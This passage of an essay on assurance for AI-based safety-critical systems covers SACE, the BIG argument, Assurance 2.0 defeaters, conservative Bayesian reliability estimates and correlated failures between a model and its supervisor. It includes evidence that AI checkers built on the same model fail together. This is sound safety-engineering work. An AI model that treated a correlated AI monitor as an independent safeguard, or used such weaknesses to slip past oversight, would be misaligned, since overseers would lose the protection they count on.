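Several of the most serious weaknesses were in how two parts worked together. SMIRK's monitor rejected correct detections, and a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo that had correctly stopped to drive past a school bus. Testing each part separately could have missed both problems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe a similar history in aviation. They attribute accidents of modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not deal with the hazards, and none to a failure of verification.

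The cases differ in what evidence engineers can get. A solver can cover a whole range of aircraft encounters, and Waymo's cars drive enough for engineers to count injuries directly. But hospital records partly reflect doctors' suspicions, and language models have no boundary to test within. A method for joining evidence therefore has to work with proofs, counts and experiments with people, and make clear which claim each supports.

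### SACE: from the whole system to the learned part

AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, starts once engineers have given the learned component its safety requirements. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, cover the work that comes before. SACE deals with a whole autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a delivery robot, in eight stages:

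1. Define what the system does by itself, where it does it, and which scenarios it will meet.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios. Each combines a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the system.
3. Write a safe operating concept, the rules of behaviour that keep those hazards under control.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. Justify the design at each level.
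6. Look for dangerous failures that the design itself introduces.
7. Show that the system stays safe outside its defined operating context.
8. Verify the requirements by testing, simulation, proof or a combination.

When the design reaches a learned component, the engineers switch to AMLAS, and its results feed back into the case for the whole system.

The stage 2 format would have suited Waymo's school-bus fault. The car is waiting beside a bus (situation), the stop arm is out (surroundings), and the car decides to move to avoid blocking the bus (decision). An analyst who worked through the car's possible decisions this way would have had a good chance of noticing that two sensible rules conflicted.

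In stage 7, engineers have to show that the system recognises the edge of its operating context, crosses it safely and has a plan for what to do outside it. The system can recognise the edge indirectly. For example, a car whose limit is a certain intensity of rain might use the sensor that speeds up its wipers. If the plan is to hand control to a person, the engineers need evidence that the person can take it. In the Tempe crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over, and a car at 45 mph covers about 700 metres in that time.

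SACE has two important limits. It takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and it covers only the work before a system enters service. The surge in sepsis alerts and the failure of Waymo's repair for closed lanes both occurred after the systems entered service.

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes using safety performance indicators to keep checking whether claims in the safety case hold during operation. For a detector of people, the indicator might be a run of five missed frames. Each such run would show engineers that a particular claim had failed and that they should look for the cause, even if the detector's average score stayed excellent.

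### The BIG Argument: who bears the risk

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place SACE and AMLAS inside a larger structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It links four kinds of argument:

- an ethical argument about who benefits, who bears the risk and how much control people keep
- a system argument, based on SACE
- an argument for each model with a specific purpose, based on AMLAS
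- an argument for any general-purpose model, about its dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them.

Engineers should be able to trace a harm at the top of a safety argument to a measurement at the bottom. For example, when software recommends drugs for sepsis, a sudden large change in the dose of a vasopressor can harm the patient. In a test on 2,160 decisions, clinicians had made such changes 3% of the time, and the original software recommended them 35% of the time. The researchers gave the model the change in dose as an input and penalised large changes during training, which reduced the software's rate to 8%. The clear link from clinical hazard to training objective makes it easy to see that the improved software still recommends such changes more than twice as often as clinicians made them.

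The ethical argument claims that no group bears risk without benefit, a claim missing from SMIRK's safety case. If the monitor keeps rejecting people in workwear, a road worker gains little from a stranger's automatic brake but still faces any extra risk from drivers who trust the brake. An average miss rate is not enough to judge whether that is acceptable.

The part for general-purpose models is the least developed. Habli and colleagues say that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has not yet been independently scrutinised. A hospital that built a sepsis assistant on a language model could reuse the developer's evidence about dangerous abilities, but would need its own evidence about patients, staff and doses.

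### Assurance 2.0: looking for reasons to doubt

SACE and BIG help engineers decide which arguments to write. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed Assurance 2.0, a set of rules for checking whether an argument holds.

It calls for each step to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. That usually requires an extra "side claim". For example, an argument that deals with each known hazard in turn needs the side claim that the list of hazards is complete. If nobody can support the side claim yet, it stays in the diagram as a visible gap.

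The engineers then search for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not support the claim, even if the claim is true. The engineers must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or record it as a remaining risk that somebody has consciously accepted. They keep the refuted ones on file so that a reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer.

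Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of its weight is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way scores zero, however impressive it looks. Bloomfield and Rushby generally recommend rough judgements such as "high" and "low" over exact numbers.

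The example of SMIRK's road worker shows how to apply these rules. The claim below combines the project's 7% limit on misses with its requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

| Element | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Within 50 metres, the component misses at most 7% of images of each type of pedestrian | Not established |
| Evidence | It missed 3.2% of all verification images at that range | Sound as a measurement |
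| Side claim | An average over three figures holds for every type of pedestrian | No support |
| Rebutting defeater | It missed the road worker in an estimated 9% of images | Stands |
| Undercutting defeater | One boy and one road worker cannot represent all children and all road workers | Stands |
| Undercutting defeater | Images from the same scenario are not independent | Answered by counting at most 1,848 scenarios instead of 87,012 images |

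Suppose an assessor thinks an average of 3.2% has a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true, and a 70% chance if one type of pedestrian exceeds the limit. The weight is then 0.2/1.6, or about 0.13. Separate results for many pedestrian figures, all below 7%, might have a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, which gives a weight of 0.8. The second kind of evidence needs a greater variety of people and a breakdown by figure, but no more images.

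The team could answer the rebutting defeater by retraining the monitor and testing it with a new figure. They could also exclude road workers from the operational design domain, but the car could still encounter them on a country road. Accepting the risk because the driver will brake would add a claim about drivers that needs its own evidence.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers a starting point for such searches by grouping doubts about published safety cases into types. The paper leaves tests with users to future work.

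Combining many judgements into one figure is harder. If a case rests on 20 independent claims and we have 95% confidence in each, the chance that all are true is 36%. If the claims are not independent, the cautious method is to add up the doubts, and 20 doubts of 5% total 100%, which leaves no guaranteed confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that each of 12 more elaborate methods could produce implausible results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic".

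The method also does not specify how much doubt is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day, and concludes that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds. Confidence figures are therefore more useful for finding the weakest claim than for certifying the whole case.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

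Critics object that a safety case can make people feel safer without changing the system. The best-known example of this criticism is the review of the Nimrod crash. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept the review's warning that the approach can degenerate into a bureaucratic exercise. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists common criticisms, including confirmation bias, poor guidance on building arguments and reliance on the surrounding regulatory culture. Beyond safety cases, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe organisations that perform risk management as an end in itself, regardless of whether it reduces risk.

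One reply is that the Nimrod case was a bad safety case, and that a good one is a way of working that engineers keep up throughout a system's life. This is reasonable, but if any failure can count as bad practice, the method could become impossible to criticise. Assurance 2.0 offers a more concrete reply, which is that a separate team can argue in a countercase that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed, and for SMIRK, sorting the published results by figure would have been enough to find one.

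Listing defeaters can also become a formality, because an author who believes in the system may list weak doubts and refute them all. A useful check is whether the safety case has ever changed anything. SMIRK's inspection led to new requirements, and Waymo reports that single events have blocked releases. Both examples are encouraging, but they come from the organisations concerned and do not measure safety.

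The engineer Nancy Leveson and other critics say that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking. Habli and colleagues report the objection and concede that organisations adopt safety cases on "face validity", meaning the method looks as though it should work. The history is hard to use as evidence because a major disaster usually prompts many reforms at once, so a later fall in accidents would not show which of them helped. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale fire, its offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and its railways after fatal accidents in 1987 and 1988.

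A controlled experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give comparable teams the same system containing planted faults, ask some teams to write a safety case with defeaters and the others to use their ordinary process, and count the faults each team found. Until someone does this on a realistic scale, the argument for safety cases rests on the plausible view that an assumption is easier to challenge once it is written down.

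### When the model and its supervisor fail together

A common argument for safety is that two layers of protection would both have to fail. Kroll and colleagues warn that multiplying the failure rates of components gives a false sense of control. The error can be large. In an invented example, a person supervises a model, and an unsafe outcome occurs when the model fails and the person misses the failure.

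| | Common situations | Rare situations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Model fails | 0.00505% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Supervisor would miss a failure | 1% | 50% | 1.49% |
| Contribution to unsafe outcomes, per million uses | 0.5 | 25 | 25.5 |

The model fails about once in 10,000 uses overall, and the supervisor's average miss rate is about 1.5%. Multiplying the two gives 1.5 unsafe outcomes per million uses. The true figure is about 25 per million, 17 times as many, because the supervisor is more likely to miss a failure in the situations where the model is more likely to fail.

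The reliability literature has a formula for the difference. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets it out for AI systems that check one another, following earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. Let b(x) be the chance that the model fails in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the supervisor misses the failure. If the two are independent within each situation, then

P(unsafe) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

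where E is the average over all use. The covariance is positive when b and t tend to be high in the same situations. With only two kinds of situation, it equals the product of their shares, multiplied by the difference in b and the difference in t:

0.99 × 0.01 × (0.005 − 0.0000505) × (0.5 − 0.01) ≈ 0.000024.

That is 24 per million, or 94% of the total risk. Multiplying the two averages would leave it out, even if both were measured perfectly.

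The supervisor's measured miss rate also depends on which failures testers use. It misses 1.49% of failures planted in proportion to ordinary use, but 25.5% of the model's own failures, half of which occur in rare situations. Ghanem proposes the ratio of the second rate to the first as a test for dependence. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and here it is about 17.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that even programs written by separate teams should be expected to fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller found that if teams use sufficiently different methods, inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, and the covariance can be negative. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies their model to neural networks. In the example above, suppose an independent sensor replaced the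 supervisor and missed 1.5% of failures in common situations but only 0.1% in rare ones. Its average miss rate would be almost the same as the supervisor's, but unsafe outcomes would fall to 0.8 per million, about half the rate expected under independence.

Experiments support the warning more often than the remedy. In 1986 Knight and Leveson (the critic of safety cases) had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

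Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, and about two-thirds of the groups had no failures. A second layer can therefore still reduce failures when the layers are dependent, but by less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests.

The benefit of a second layer can nearly disappear when both layers use the same model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), one agent failed 39.4% of its missions and a second agent on the same model failed 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed in 14.6% of missions, but both failed in 36.3%. Agents from different vendors still tended to fail together, though less strongly. This is direct evidence against counting an AI checker as an independent safeguard merely because it runs separately.

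A change in use can be as harmful as a worse model. If rare situations grow from 1% to 20% of use, because the system moves to a new city or a pandemic changes who is in hospital, unsafe outcomes rise to about 500 per million, even with the same model and an equally competent supervisor. Measuring both averages again and multiplying them would give an estimate of only 112 per million.

### Combining engineering evidence with failure-free operation

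The 3/p rule uses only a system's test results. Engineers may also have reviewed the system's design, tested its parts and used similar systems for years, and Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive.

Hardly anyone can honestly specify a complete prior distribution for a failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives a more realistic example of what an engineer might say: "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor finds the one that gives the least favourable answer and reports that answer.

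For the pedestrian brake in the small safety case, the claim was a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. Suppose engineering evidence justifies 80% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 10,000. After n independent encounters without a miss, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

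0.8 × 0.99999^n / (0.8 × 0.99999^n + 0.2 × 0.9999^n).

This reaches 95% after about 17,300 encounters, compared with 30,000 under the 3/p rule. The 95% in the 3/p rule limits how often a bad brake would pass the test, while the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief that depends on the initial 80%. If the engineering evidence justifies an initial belief of only 50%, reaching 95% takes about 32,700 encounters.

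Vague engineering evidence may not help. If the engineers can say only that they are 80% confident the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability just below that limit and 20% just above it. Test results can't distinguish two rates that are almost equal, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 80% however long the test runs.

A single miss would make the worst-case confidence collapse, because the 80% statement allows a failure rate of zero, which one miss disproves. Assessors can prevent this by setting a lower limit on the rate. This is realistic for learned components because, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out, vehicle software that relies on machine learning cannot be expected to be free of faults. With a lower limit of one in a million and one miss, the brake would need about 62,000 encounters,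 more than the 47,000 under the ordinary rule, so engineering evidence does not always shorten a test.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that an answer is conservative only for a particular claim, set of beliefs and statistical model. The usual model treats trials as independent, and small departures from independence can change the result considerably.

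Poor records can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a safety monitor that made 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were of each kind.

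The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. If 1% of the 17,300 encounters are in rare situations, the record contains about 173 of them. By the 3/p rule, that is only enough to support a claim that the failure rate in those situations is below about 1.7%. The record would provide very little evidence about a street where such situations make up 20% of encounters.

Evidence from a similar system can mislead in the same way. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing told regulators a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which nobody had explained to its pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

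Researchers are working on methods for carrying evidence from one version of a system to the next. Salako and Muhammad cite results that use safe operation before a change to support claims about the system after it. These results assume that the change is an improvement. The Waymo release that introduced the school-bus fault shows how that assumption can fail.

### Choosing the next piece of evidence

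Engineers never have time to answer every doubt, so they need to know which one matters most. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying out different values to see where the largest effects are. In the supervised model, this is what happens when each input doubles:

| Input that doubles | Unsafe outcomes per million, up from 25.5 |
|---|---|
| Model's failure rate in common situations | 26 |
| Supervisor's miss rate in common situations | 26 |
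| Model's failure rate in rare situations | 50.5 |
| Supervisor's miss rate in rare situations | 50.5 |
| Share of rare situations | 50.5 |

Data are easiest to collect from ordinary use, but they mostly concern the first two rows. Thirty thousand random uses would include about 300 rare situations, with one or two failures by the model. Three thousand tests, all drawn from rare situations, would take a tenth of the work and produce about 15 failures, enough to reveal the weakness and begin to study it.

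Doubling any of the last three inputs has the same effect, but some can increase more than others. The supervisor already misses half the failures in rare situations, so that rate can at most double, while the share of rare situations could rise twentyfold. That share is also easy to measure, because counting situations doesn't require anyone to establish whether the model was right, so the first step should be to count them continuously. If the acceptable limit is 50 unsafe outcomes per million, the safety claim fails when rare situations exceed about 2% of use, and that figure can serve as a safety performance indicator.

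Tests of the model in rare situations come next. A study of the supervisor is worth its cost if the safety case will keep relying on the supervisor in those situations. If the engineers already expect to add a different sensor, they should instead spend the money on finding out whether that sensor fails in the same situations as the model.

How far to go down this list depends on the harm. At a million uses a day, the system produces about 25 unsafe outcomes a day. If each one delays a taxi, counting may be enough. If each one could injure somebody, and the system can recognise rare situations, the engineers should keep it out of them until they have better evidence.

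The decision also carries risk. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend considering how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone detects it, and whether the decision can be reversed. Suppose rare situations rise to 20% of use and nobody notices for ten days. At a million uses a day, the system would cause about 5,000 unsafe outcomes. In a trial limited to 10,000 uses a day, with a check every evening and the authority to stop, it would cause about five. The trial can therefore start with much weaker evidence than the full release, and it can supply some of the evidence the full release needs.
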